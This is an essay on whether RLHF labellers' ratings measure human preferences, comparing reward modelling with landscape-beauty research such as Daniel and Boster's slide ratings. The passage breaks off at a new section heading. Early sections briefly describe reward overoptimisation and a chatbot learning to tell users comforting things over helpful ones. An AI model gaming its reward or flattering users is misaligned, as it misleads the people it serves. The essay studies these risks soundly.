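# Do labellers' ratings of AI outputs measure human preferences?

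## From a rating to a reward, and what would make the rating valid

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. A developer pays or asks people, called labellers, to judge sample outputs. The developer then fits a second model, the reward model, to those judgments, and trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. ChatGPT is the best-known product of the method. The method is appealing because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when nobody could write down a rule for what makes an answer good. It also relies on labellers' ratings measuring what people prefer. Whether they do is a measurement question of a kind that psychologists and survey researchers were asking long before chatbots existed.

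### From one click to a trained model

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT running GPT-4o wrote them in February 2025 in response to the same request. One is in neat couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other is looser and draws on the old story that a goldfish remembers only three seconds, so every lap of the bowl feels new. Developers turn to preferences for tasks like this, which have no answer key.

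Suppose a labeller picks the second of two poems. She has made a pairwise comparison, choosing the better item rather than scoring each one. Some interfaces also let labellers record how much better it is. An early one at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-point scale with no tie, so labellers had to favour one item, while Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, allowed ties. Lambert writes that almost everyone then discards the degree of preference for training and keeps only "chosen" and "rejected". The resulting record is the same whether the labeller slightly preferred the second poem or loved it, and it doesn't include her reason.

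The reward model learns from many such records. It is typically a language model with a new final layer that returns one number for a piece of text, and training pushes the number for chosen text above the number for rejected text. Developers can check the model on comparisons held back from training. Lambert and Calandra, citing work from 2022, report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that accuracy on these comparisons often peaks at 60 to 75%.

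In the last stage, the chatbot writes new outputs, the reward model scores them in place of the labellers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores. Lambert and Calandra note that engineers habitually treat a rising reward as a sign of a better chatbot, and that nobody has proven the link. Past some point, the outputs can get worse while the reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

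### Where the meaning can get lost

The labeller's click is several steps away from anything a user cares about. Researchers of landscape preferences study what sort of places people find beautiful or want to spend time in, and they take much the same steps with photographs.

| Step | Rating a forest | Rating a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What people care about | Being in the place | An answer that is right and that helps |
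| The stand-in: what the rater sees | A photograph | Two texts on a screen, often answering someone else's question |
| The response | A number on a scale | A click on A or B |
| Pooling | An average over raters | A reward model fitted to many labellers' clicks |
| What the pooled score is for | Choosing among a few sites or plans | Training the chatbot towards whatever scores highest |

How much the stand-in leaves out varies a great deal. It leaves out almost nothing for the goldfish poem, since a user would read the same lines as the labeller. It leaves out much more when someone asks a chatbot about a headache that has lasted a week. He cares about what happens to the headache, while the labeller, who probably doesn't have one, only compares two paragraphs.

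The bottom row of the table also matters. A forest manager who trusts a slightly wrong rating may pick the second-best of four sites. Training a chatbot, however, searches an enormous range of possible text, so it can find outputs that people rate highly but that do them no good, if such outputs exist.

Landscape research is a useful comparison because it can directly test whether ratings of a stand-in match ratings of the real thing. Heft's *What's Wrong with Using Photographs of the Environment in Environmental Perception Research?* recounts that researchers adopted photographs for practical reasons. Photographs keep the light and weather constant, let one study cover many places, and spare participants the travel. Using them assumes that people respond to a picture roughly as they would to the place. Researchers can test this by taking people to a forest, collecting their ratings there,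 and comparing them with ratings of photographs taken from the same spot.

Hoffman and Palmer (1995), in *Validity of using photographs to simulate visible qualities of forest recreation environments*, reviewed tests of this sort and added three of their own from forests in the northeastern United States. Photographs worked well for scenes inside a stand of trees, but less well for scenes that belonged to a wider vista, where a picture may fail to convey the surroundings. Photographs are therefore likely to be poorer substitutes when much of what matters lies outside the frame. The headache answer is closer to this case, because much of what matters about it lies outside the text the labeller sees.

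Palmer and Hoffman (2001), in *Rating reliability and representation validity in scenic landscape assessments*, searched the literature on scenic assessment and found that relatively few studies reported any figure for how repeatable or valid their ratings were, and that the published figures gave cause for some concern. The field does have tests, though, and the equivalent for a chatbot would be to have the same person judge an answer on the screen and again after acting on it.

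The wording of the question can also determine what a test finds. Heft describes an experiment that he and a colleague, Poe, published in 2005. Participants saw landscapes either as a video clip or as a single frame from the video, and answered two questions about each. They gave clips and stills similar ratings when asked how much they would like to spend time at the site, but rated the stills higher when asked how much they liked looking at the display. So the still was a fair substitute for the video only under the first question. The two questions differed in their judgment criterion, the standard a rater applies when turning an impression into a score. A labeller asked "Which response is better?" has to supply much of that standard herself.

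### Reliability and validity

Social scientists use two terms to distinguish these problems. Reliability is how far repeated measurements give the same result, and validity is how far a measurement captures what people take it to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains reliability with a person's height. If the reading changes by several inches from one day to the next, something is wrong, perhaps because the person sometimes wears shoes. If the person wore the same boots for every measurement, the readings would agree but all be too high, so they would be reliable but not valid.

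A measure can fail in several ways, so there are several kinds of validity. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate them with income as a measure of someone's social and economic standing. Income has face validity, meaning that its results look plausible, because it ranks a chief executive above a barista. It does worse on content validity, which is how fully a measure covers what it is meant to measure, because it ignores wealth and so ranks an artist with a fortune but a tiny income far too low.

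Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other, established measures of the same thing. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave one American schoolteacher a low score, while her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all praised her. Such a conflict is a reason to examine the score closely. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not also capture something else. Some American hospitals' software used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how much care the patient needed, so it partly measured who had been able to get care. Chatbot ratings can have the same problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer.

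The remaining two kinds of validity matter most for stand-ins. Predictive validity is how well a measurement predicts something else. Height predicts weight fairly well, and a good rating should predict later behaviour, experience or outcomes fairly well too. Representation validity, a term from landscape research, is how closely people's responses to a stand-in match their responses to the thing it represents. For example, photographs of a hotel room have high representation validity if people respond to them much as they would to the room itself.

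Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is a matter of degree. It also depends on how the ratings are used. The same ratings of forest photographs might be excellent for choosing a calendar picture and poor for deciding where to put a campsite.

### Three things that "preference" can mean

A rating can be a valid measure of preference only once it is clear which kind of preference it is meant to measure. Suppose the person with the headache says he wants frank medical advice but, offered two answers, picks the one that tells him not to worry. A year later he wishes he had picked the other, which told him to see a doctor. What he says he wants, what he chooses and what he endorses on reflection do not all match, and each has some claim to be his preference.

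Economists have argued over this for decades. Lambert cites Amartya Sen, who wrote in 1973 that choice and preference are different. Lambert also cites Albert Hirschman, who observed in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wants not to want cigarettes. Lambert takes Hirschman's point to mean that preferences may be unmeasurable. That seems too strong, because we can ask a smoker what he would rather want and get an informative answer, although a single click on A or B won't give us that information.

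Of the three, a labeller's click is closest to a statement about which text is better. It is less like a choice, because she gives up nothing by choosing and doesn't have to live with either answer. The standard she applies is partly her employer's, since developers generally tell labellers in detail which styles or values to prioritise, as Lambert and Calandra note. A user who rates an answer to his own question is nearer to making a real choice, but he too usually rates it before he knows how things turn out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) worry in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data contain real preferences, that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

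### What a 73% vote can mean

To turn clicks into rewards, most developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the idea, each player has a fixed ability and chance enters in the individual game. Carried over to text, each answer has a fixed reward, r, and chance enters in the individual vote:

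P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding ten to both doesn't change the probability. If 73 labellers in 100 pick A, the gap is rA − rB = ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99, or about 1. A reward model that returns this gap has captured all the information in the votes about the pair, but always predicting A would still match only 73% of them. This is one reason to be careful with the accuracies of 60 to 75% above. Some of the shortfall may come from bad modelling, and some may come from labellers who disagree with each other or with themselves.

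The formula cannot represent some patterns of preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes favour A over B, B over C and C over A, because a different feature stands out in each comparison. No three numbers can reproduce that pattern. Even where the formula fits perfectly, the number it returns is ambiguous. For example, each of these three populations would give A 73% of the vote.

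| Population | Vote for A | Switch sides if asked again | Would take a "no preference" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% always prefer A, 27% always prefer B | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Every rater chooses A 73% of the time | 73% | 39% | 0% |
| 46% firmly prefer A, 54% have no preference and answer at random | 73% | 27% | 54% |

In the third population, the random answers split evenly, so A gets 46% of the vote from its supporters and 27% from people with no view. With an even split, at most 54% of people can have no view if A gets 73% of the vote, because with any more A would fall short of 73% even if everyone else supported it.

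The right response differs in each case. If 27% of people reliably want B, a developer might give them B. If every rater leans mildly towards A, averaging is harmless. If most people have no view, it makes sense to ask a better question or leave the pair out. But a reward model trained on only one forced vote per person learns a gap of about 1 in all three cases. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of these votes alone can reliably tell the cases apart. When two populations produce the same votes, any test that uses only those votes must be wrong about one of them at least half the time.

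Different questions would help. The table's third column shows that asking each labeller twice is enough to separate these three populations, but it is not enough in general. If the 54% who have no view were instead torn between real considerations and chose A half the time, they would switch sides exactly as often as the coin-tossers. Only a "no preference" button would tell the two groups apart. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeat questions and an option to abstain each recover information that the other misses. Their evidence is a proof plus simulated votes, so it establishes what forced votes cannot reveal, but not which population real labellers resemble.

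The even split is also a generous assumption. Suppose 27% of people firmly prefer B, and the other 73% have no view and pick whichever answer is longer. If A is longer, it will also get 73% of the vote, and training will push the chatbot towards A even though nobody prefers it.

### The three assumptions

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a developer who treats the pooled number as a measure of preference must assume that each person has a preference about the outputs, that the labelling task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the true signal when labellers disagree.

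The 54% with no view violate the first assumption. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question a non-attitude. The second assumption covers the stand-in, the interface and the judgment criterion. It can fail even when everyone has firm views, for instance if one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The population that splits 73 to 27 violates the third assumption, because it has no single preference that pooling could recover.

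Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these assumptions hold well enough for many tasks, especially where one answer is clearly better than the other. They also accept that a labeller who would choose A in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on, provided that the other 25% reflects considerations she cares about and not the order in which the answers appeared. They object to the field's priorities. Researchers have put great effort into pooling ratings and into the training that follows, and a growing literature disputes the third assumption because disagreement may reflect real differences in values, but much of that literature still takes the first two assumptions for granted. Checking those two requires asking labellers the same question more than once, and in the most widely used RLHF datasets the same person rarely rates the same output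 twice.

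## Forest areas judged from colour slides

In the early 1970s many Americans objected to how the US Forest Service managed public land, often because of how forests looked after logging. Foresters could estimate how much timber, water and grazing a plan would yield, but they had no accepted way to quantify scenery. In *Measuring Landscape Esthetics*, Daniel and Boster (1976) proposed the Scenic Beauty Estimation (SBE) method, which turns people's ratings of colour slides into a single number for an area of forest. Daniel was a psychologist at the University of Arizona and Boster an economist at the Forest Service. SBE is still in use, according to the Institution of Environmental Sciences' *The challenges of natural beauty measurement*.

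Daniel and Boster preferred pictures to written questions because wording can change the answer. People generally agree that "small clearings in the forest" add to its beauty, but could well say the opposite about "small clearcut patches". Surveys also find strong support for natural landscapes, but people who see unlabelled photographs frequently prefer intensively managed land, often saying it looks more natural. When people rate a picture, they are at least responding to something they can see.

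### Random views, a few seconds each

A photographer who looks for good views will make the forest look better than it is, so Daniel and Boster had the views chosen at random. Their photographer divides an area into parts of about equal size and crosses each one on a random compass bearing. After a set number of paces he stops, turns to another random bearing and takes a picture at eye level. In the main experiments he took 50 slides per area, and Daniel and Boster drew 25 of them at random to show. They later found that 15 were enough.

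They then shuffle the slides from the different areas together and show them to a group, usually of 20 to 30 people. The observers first see a quick run of slides to get an idea of the range. Each slide is then shown for 5 to 8 seconds while every observer writes down a score from 0 (very low scenic quality) to 9 (very high). Longer exposures bored people, and only the keenest could reliably judge more than about 100 slides. Observers do not learn how many areas the slides come from or what sort of areas they are.

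The instructions ask observers to think about "the area in which the slide was taken" rather than the slide itself. This is an odd thing to ask when they have eight seconds and a randomly chosen view. One slide might show little more than a tree trunk, so the observer has to guess at the forest around it. The procedure doesn't check whether observers follow this instruction, and Heft and Poe's experiment with clips and stills suggests that the difference between judging a place and judging a picture can matter. The random sampling still offers some protection, because even if observers judge each slide as a picture, the average over 25 random views reflects what someone would see when looking around the area.

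Daniel and Boster could have asked for pairwise comparisons instead. They point out that ten scenes make 45 pairs, and by the same arithmetic 100 slides would make 4,950. Scoring requires far fewer judgements. Scores also give some information about how far apart two scenes are, which a single choice between two items does not. The drawback is that one person may give a scene a 7 where another with the same opinion of it gives a 5.

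### What a score is made of

Daniel and Boster treat a score as depending on both how beautiful the observer perceives the scene to be and her judgment criterion, which is the set of cut-offs she brings with her. If the scene reaches her cut-off for a 7 but not her cut-off for an 8, she writes down 7. The researcher sees the 7 but not her perception or her cut-offs.

Cut-offs can move while the perception stays the same. Someone who has only known cactus and mesquite may rate any forest generously, while someone who grew up among Californian redwoods may find the same forest unimpressive. Cut-offs can also move with the situation, as we tend to praise a plot of land when a friend has just bought it and hold back when a salesman is trying to sell it to us.

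To show how this affects the scores, Daniel and Boster invented three observers, A, B and C, and their average scores for four landscapes on a scale from 1 to 10. The right-hand columns show each observer's scores minus his score for landscape I.

| Landscape | A | B | C | A, adjusted | B, adjusted | C, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
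| III | 8 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| IV | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On the raw scores, B appears to like every landscape more than A does. After the subtraction their scores are identical, which suggests that B has lower cut-offs. But B might really enjoy every forest more, by the same amount each time, and the subtraction would remove that difference too. This uncertainty doesn't matter to a manager choosing among four sites, since A and B would choose the same one.

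C's scores are harder to adjust because they run from 1 to 5 while A's run from 1 to 8, and subtracting a constant can't change the width of a range. C may see less difference between the landscapes than A does, or he may see exactly what A sees but avoid the top of the scale.

The usual remedy is to standardise each observer's scores by subtracting his overall average and dividing by the standard deviation of all his scores, which measures their spread. Daniel and Boster object that this spread includes both variation among slides of the same area and variation between areas. An observer who distinguishes sharply between areas therefore has a large overall spread, and dividing by it shrinks the differences he saw between them.

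### How the estimate cancels the criterion

The SBE compares whole distributions of scores. For each observer and each area, the analyst works out what share of the slides reached each score or better. He converts each share into a z value, which is its position on a standard normal curve: a share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. He averages the z values for each area and compares the averages:

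SBE = 100 × (mean z of the area − mean z of a comparison area)

The comparison area scores zero by definition. The multiplication by 100 only gets rid of the decimal point.

In a made-up example, two observers rate two areas on a three-point scale (low, middle, high). They see the same beauty in each area but apply different standards.

| Observer and area | Middle or high | High | z values | Mean z |
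|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, area P | 50% | 16% | 0, −1 | −0.5 |
| Lenient, area Q | 84% | 50% | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Strict, area P | 16% | 2% | −1, −2 | −1.5 |
| Strict, area Q | 50% | 16% | 0, −1 | −0.5 |

Both observers give area Q an SBE of 100 relative to area P. If we had instead averaged their ratings, scoring low, middle and high as 1, 2 and 3, the gap between the areas would have been 0.68 for the lenient observer and 0.48 for the strict one, even though they saw the same thing.

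A little algebra explains why this works. Suppose that the perceived beauty of views in an area follows a normal curve with mean μ and spread σ, and that an observer's cut-off for some score is c. The share of views that reach the cut-off then has a z value of (μ − c)/σ. Averaging over all the cut-offs replaces c with their mean, and subtracting one area from another removes that mean altogether:

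(μQ − c)/σ − (μP − c)/σ = (μQ − μP)/σ

So the estimate doesn't depend on how lenient an observer is or how widely he spaces his cut-offs. Observer C's SBEs will match A's if he was only avoiding the top of the scale, but they will stay smaller if he sees less difference between the areas relative to the variation within each.

The cancellation depends on c being the same for both areas. An observer who holds one area to a higher standard will score it just as if he found it less beautiful, and no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. Daniel and Boster guard against this mainly by showing the slides in random order and without labels, which gives the observer little basis for applying different standards to different areas.

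### New slides and new observers

Daniel and Boster tested reliability in eight experiments, most of them on the same six areas of the Coconino National Forest in Arizona. Four used slides from 1971 and four used slides from 1972, and each used a new group of college students as observers. Within each year, the estimates barely changed from one experiment to the next. Two of the 1972 experiments used completely separate sets of random slides, and their estimates still agreed closely.

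The areas ranked in the same order in both years, but the 1972 ratings were lower and differed less between areas. Daniel and Boster suggest that the season partly explains the change, since the 1971 slides were taken in early autumn, after the rains, and the 1972 slides in the drier summer. Loggers had also started work in part of the comparison area, so the photographer could not go back there. The method's ratings therefore apply to a forest at one time of year, and a general rating would require slides from several seasons.

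The researchers chose not to test reliability by showing the same people the same slides twice. They argued that the method includes every step from the walk with the compass to the final calculation, so a proper test has to repeat them all. If new photographs and new observers give the same estimate, that is stronger evidence of reliability than agreement from observers who remember the slides.

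This seems right for a forest manager, but it doesn't show whether any individual would give the same answer again. Averages can be very steady even when individual scores are not. If every score had an independent random error of 2 points on the ten-point scale, an average over 25 observers and 25 slides would have an error of only 2/√625, or 0.08 points. The eight experiments would look just as good with careless students as with careful ones, provided the carelessness was random. Someone with a single judgment per item could not use averaging to reduce the error in each one.

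### Agreement with other measures

A reliable estimate can still measure the wrong thing, so Daniel and Boster compared SBEs with other evidence. In two experiments they took people to the forests, and the estimates from slides correlated with those from the visits at 0.97 and 0.98.

They also had a convergent check of the kind Jacobs and Wallach describe. Two colleagues had taken 180-degree panoramas of four of the same areas and asked observers to choose the more scenic panorama in each pair.

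| Area | Share choosing it, in pairs | SBE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 2 |
| 4 | 24% | −37 |
| 2 | 18% | −66 |
| 5 | 5% | −78 |

The two methods put the four areas in the same order, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. The distances between areas agree much less well. Of the three steps down the ranking, the one from area 2 to area 5 is the largest in the pairwise choices (13 points) but the smallest in the SBEs (12). The step from area 3 to area 4 is the smallest in the choices (5 points) but the largest in the SBEs (39). Daniel and Boster don't discuss this, and the different photographs may account for it. But they hoped that planners would put SBEs into mathematical models alongside timber and water, which requires the distances to be meaningful as well as the order.

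The most impressive evidence is that very different groups of people mostly agreed. Daniel and Boster showed slides of six more areas, A to F, to 26 groups of 7 to 114 people, including cattle growers, foresters, environmentalists, landscape architects and parishioners of a Catholic church. Nearly all the groups found area D the most beautiful, or level with area A, and area C the least. Area D was an intensively managed pasture with grass under the trees and little dead wood on the ground. In area C, loggers had removed about three-quarters of the trees and left the debris in long piles. Only the cattle growers differed, rating C about as scenic as A.

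Environmentalists rated the managed area D as highly as area A, which had last been logged about 25 years earlier. This would have been hard to learn by asking them what they thought of intensive management. Landscape architects gave the lowest raw scores of any group, but they ranked the areas in nearly the same order as the foresters did. That agreement was hard to see in the raw averages but clear in the SBEs.

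Comparing the groups was easier because every area was ponderosa pine forest, most of it on fairly flat ground, and all the groups saw the same slides. Daniel and Boster warn that they don't know how well each group's volunteers represented its members.

### The other scenes and the label

One objection is that a scene's score depends on the other slides shown with it. If a set of pine forests includes the Grand Canyon, observers who try to use the whole scale, as instructed, will reserve the 9 for the canyon and rate the forests lower. Daniel and Boster tested a milder version. They replaced a clearcut and a strip-cut area with a burnt forest and a park-like stand of mature pines, and the estimates for the other four areas hardly changed. They conceded that including the Grand Canyon might change the estimates. In *Context Effects in Perceived Environmental Quality Assessment*, Brown and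 Daniel (1987) later examined how the selection of scenes shifts ratings.

If the canyon makes an observer stricter about every forest equally, the arithmetic cancels the change. But it can't recover distinctions that the observer has stopped making. If he now rates every forest 1 or 2, most of his cut-offs lie far above all of them, and the few that remain reveal little about which forest is better. Two studies with different comparison areas also have no common zero, so a researcher can't compare their SBEs unless the studies share an area that can link them.

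Labels are a more serious problem. Each label applies to only one area, so any effect it has on an observer's standards will not cancel out when areas are compared. L. M. Anderson published evidence in 1981 that land-use designations affect how beautiful people find forest landscapes. In Daniel and Boster's model, a designation such as "wilderness" could change what the observer sees or how strictly she judges it, and we could not tell which from her scores.

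Daniel and Boster gave observers no labels. This protects the comparison, but the unlabelled rating isn't obviously the true one. Visitors to a wilderness area usually know they are in one, and knowing it may be part of what they enjoy. *Is Scenic Beauty a Proxy for Acceptable Management?* (Ribe, 2002) reviews several studies of how information affects observers. People disliked a view with dead or burnt trees less when they were told about the trees, while information about management that had no obvious bearing on the view had no clear effect on beauty ratings. In Ribe's earlier work, information changed judgments of whether a forest's condition was acceptable more than judgments of its beauty.

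### Beautiful and acceptable

Managers often care most about whether the public will accept a plan. American planning law requires an assessment of how the plan will affect the view, but not of whether the public will accept it. Planners have therefore tended to use scenery as a proxy, assuming that people will accept whatever looks good. Ribe set out to test that assumption.

He recruited members of 57 organisations in Oregon and Washington during the dispute over the northern spotted owl, in which protecting the bird's habitat meant less logging. He sorted 1,035 people into three camps by their answers to questions about the owl: 357 who favoured using the forests for production, 350 who favoured protecting them, and 328 who sided with neither. They rated 110 mountain scenes ranging from wilderness to fresh clearcuts. Some groups scored the scenes for beauty, from −5 to +5. Others used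 the same scale to score how acceptable each scene was as the condition of a national forest.

Everyone found the most beautiful scenes acceptable, but people disagreed about the less beautiful ones. Those who favoured production gave higher scores for acceptability than for beauty, and on average hardly ever found a scene unacceptable, however ugly they thought it. Those who favoured protection gave lower scores for acceptability than for beauty, and rejected the ugly scenes. The two groups differed by an average of 2.95 points on acceptability and 1.68 points on beauty.

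Ribe compared raw averages without converting them to SBEs, so part of the 1.68-point gap could be a difference in judgment criterion. The gap also widened as the scenes got uglier. Clearcuts may really look worse to people who want forests protected, or one group, like observer C, may have used less of the scale, and raw averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

Removing the criterion would be a mistake for ratings of acceptability, however, because people accept a plan only if it meets their standard, so the manager needs to know that standard too. Two groups could have identical SBEs for six logging plans even though one group would accept all six and the other would challenge all six in court. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula has the same limitation, because it too learns only the differences between items' scores.

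In Ribe's study, average ratings of beauty and acceptability did not differ significantly, either across all 1,035 people or within the unaligned camp. Ribe concludes that beauty is a fair proxy for acceptability among the general public if the sample is neutral or balances the opposing sides. He had balanced his own sample by recruiting until the camps were about equal in size, so the two opposing camps' errors cancelled out in the pooled average. Beauty therefore appeared to be a good proxy, even though it was a poor guide to what roughly two-thirds of the sample would accept. If the sample had included twice as many loggers, the pooled averages could have differed.

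### Carlson and Ribe on whether ratings can measure beauty

All of these objections concern how to interpret a rating. In 1977 the philosopher Allen Carlson asked whether public ratings were the right evidence for scenic beauty at all. He was partly criticising the work of Elwood Shafer, who predicted people's preferences by measuring the areas and outlines of features such as vegetation and water in photographs. Shafer and Meitz (1970) had found in *It seems possible to quantify scenic beauty in photographs* that recreationists in Utah and New York preferred the same kinds of forest landscape in black-and-white prints.

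Carlson did not think this sort of agreement settled the matter. Palmer (2024), in *The Perception of Landscape Visual Quality by Environmental Professionals and Local Citizens*, quotes the main passages of the exchange. Carlson wanted judgments from "environmental critics", who would have an ecologist's or geologist's knowledge of a landscape and the trained sensibility of an artist or art critic. He also thought Shafer's measurements described the contents of a scene poorly.

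Carlson had accused the researchers of making an egalitarian assumption, that everybody's judgment counts equally, and a formalist one, that a landscape's beauty lies in the shapes, colours and composition that a photograph can record. Ribe replied in 1982 that both assumptions had some validity, but that the research didn't need either. He argued that relating measurable features of a landscape to people's responses was useful anyway, because it made decisions about the land better informed and easier to defend. Palmer takes Ribe's central argument to be the democratic one that officials who look after a landscape should largely reflect the values of its citizens. Carlson answered in 1984 that he still questioned public preferences as the indicator of aesthetic quality.

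They seem to be arguing partly about different things. Daniel and Boster define scenic beauty as something we infer from an observer's judgment, and claim only to measure *perceived* beauty. On that definition, the critics Carlson favours are just more observers. His point is much stronger if the question is whether a landscape deserves admiration, because an observer who has eight seconds to look and knows no ecology may well admire a dying forest. Similarly, nobody needs training to say whether a chatbot's poem about a goldfish is charming, but a doctor can see things in the headache answer that an ordinary labeller cannot.

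Carlson suggested that researchers might apply Shafer's method to the critics' preferences, and Palmer did something close to it. He had 69 registered voters in Dennis, a town on Cape Cod, and 67 landscape architects and planners from the US Army Corps of Engineers sort the same 56 photographs of the town by scenic quality. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96, but their reasons differed more. When they described the worst scenes, 42% of the features citizens named concerned development, compared with 29% for the professionals, who talked more about a lack of naturalness.

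The high correlation suggests that, at least in Dennis, asking the public and asking the planners would give similar results. It is weaker evidence against Carlson. Planners at the Corps of Engineers are environmental specialists, but they are not obviously the rare people he had in mind, and the photographs covered the town's whole range of scenery, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A panel of real critics might also disagree among themselves, so someone would still have to pool their ratings. The Macaulay Institute's *Landscape Preference and Perception*, a review of the field, cites work from 1982 in which the people who knew most about their local landscapes disagreed with each other more than the others did.

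Carlson's later philosophy objects to using photographs in place of landscapes. As van Etteger explains in *The Forest, the Trees and the Science of Scenery*, the objection is that a photograph makes us look at a landscape as if it were a painting. Carlson accepts that this is one part of appreciating a place, but a person in a forest is surrounded by it and also hears it, smells it and feels the ground. Daniel and Boster's correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 don't answer this objection, because they asked the people they took to the forest and the people who viewed the slides for the same thing, a score for scenic beauty.

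## Hikers who rated the same places on site and from photographs

Daniel and Boster's correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 between ratings from slides and ratings from forest visits compare averages over groups of people, as does most of the evidence for using photographs. This evidence shows that the area visitors like best on average will probably also be the one people looking at slides like best on average, but not that any one person would give a photograph the same score she gave the place.

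According to the Macaulay Institute's review, Shuttleworth looked at eight of these tests in 1980 and found that people who judged photographs gave ratings similar to those of other people who judged the scenery in the field. In his own experiment, he found very few significant differences between the two sets of responses. Responses to colour photographs were closer to those in the field than responses to black-and-white ones, which were more extreme. Photographs worked better for judging a landscape as a whole than for judging its details.

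Ten years later, Stamps combined eleven studies that compared ratings of photographs with ratings on site, and found a correlation of 0.86, where 0 means the two sets of ratings are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The ratings of photographs therefore account for about 74% of the variation in the ratings on site. Stamps concluded that researchers could use photographs without much worry.

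Heft disagrees, pointing out that many of the studies behind the field's confidence never compared a photograph with a place. They compared colour pictures with black-and-white ones, or foresters with the public. That is a fair objection to the literature reviews of the 1980s, but not to Stamps, whose eleven studies did make the comparison. Heft doubts that those eleven were similar enough to combine, though he says he is judging only from their titles. Variety isn't obviously a weakness, since a forest manager would like to know that photographs work in many sorts of places. The greater danger is that a combined figure hides the places where photographs fail. In an experiment that Kroh and Gimblett published in 1992, rankings of scenes on site had little correlation with rankings in the laboratory.

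### Ninety hikers and twelve sites

Hull and Stewart (1992) had 90 hikers rate the scenery at 12 sites along a route through a national forest. The same hikers rated colour photographs of the sites three months after the hike and again nine months after it. Hull and Stewart could then calculate the correlation between on-site and photograph ratings separately for each hiker.

Heft reports that these individual correlations averaged 0.60. For 20% of the hikers the correlation was above 0.80, but for 38% (34 people) it was not statistically significant. Eleven of the 12 sites also got higher ratings from photographs than on site.

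If ratings roughly follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.60 means that a hiker who rates one site above another from photographs will also rate it higher on the trail about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Photographs may have worked moderately well for some of the 38% of hikers without a significant correlation. With only 12 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a hiker with a correlation of 0.50 would fall short. Twelve sites also give only a rough estimate of any hiker's correlation. If every hiker's true correlation were 0.60, chance alone would put about 45% of them below the threshold for significance and about 11% above 0.80. Hull and Stewart found 38% and 20%. The extra hikers above 0.80 suggest that photographs work better for some people than for others, but the counts don't point to a distinct third of the hikers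 for whom photographs fail.

A correlation doesn't measure whether the photographs scored higher than the sites. If a hiker gave every photograph exactly two points more than its site, her correlation would still be 1. Eleven of the 12 sites scored higher in photographs, which would rarely happen by chance, so the photographs probably did make the places look better. Heft also writes that sites on downhill stretches scored higher on site than in photographs. This is hard to reconcile with the 11 to 1 split unless only one of the sites was on the way down.

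Hikers also tended to rate views more highly when walking downhill than uphill, so the on-site ratings partly reflect the effort of getting there. Gyllin and Grahn (2015), in *Semantic Assessments of Experienced Biodiversity from Photographs and On-Site Observations*, cite researchers who think the circumstances of a visit can disturb a person's judgment of the scenery, which would make photographs the better test. Which is better depends on what the rating is for. The hikers' tiredness is irrelevant to protecting the view from a road, but it matters for planning a trail, because the climb is part of what people will experience.

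Hull and Stewart's test may have overstated how well ratings from photographs match ratings on site, because their hikers had already been to every site and a picture could remind them of the day. *The Importance of Site Familiarity to Landscape Photographic Assessments*, a study of 28 black-and-white photographs of a peninsula in Michigan, found that visiting the area raised people's ratings of some of the photographs. People who have never seen a place have only the picture to go on, so their ratings might match their later experience less well than the hikers' did.

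### How averages can agree when people don't

In an invented example, two people rate three sites, first on the spot and then from photographs. The group's two sets of ratings match perfectly, even though neither person's own ratings match at all.

| Site | Rater 1, on site | Rater 2, on site | Average, on site | Rater 1, photograph | Rater 2, photograph | Average, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
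| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The average ratings on site and from photographs are identical, so their correlation is 1. But each rater reversed his order of the places between the two, and each individual correlation is −1. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that photographs are a perfect substitute for site visits.

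Real raters are unlikely to swap places so neatly. The more realistic case is a group whose members share a little taste and differ in everything else. Suppose that the ratings of any two people correlate at only 0.25, whether they are rating the sites, the photographs or one of each. When we average over a group, the shared part stays the same size while the rest mostly cancels out. The correlation between the averages of two separate groups, each with n people, is then

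n × 0.25 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.25)

For groups of 30, this comes to 0.91. So people who barely agree with each other can produce group averages that agree closely. The 0.91 doesn't measure how consistent each person is, and neither do Daniel and Boster's steady averages.

Hull and Stewart's 0.60 doesn't contradict Stamps's 0.86 or Daniel and Boster's 0.97, because it describes a typical person and the other two describe groups. Gyllin and Grahn note that the differences between the hikers' individual judgments cancelled out in the group averages. They also take the study as a warning that systematic errors could bias those averages.

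### How much of the disagreement is noise

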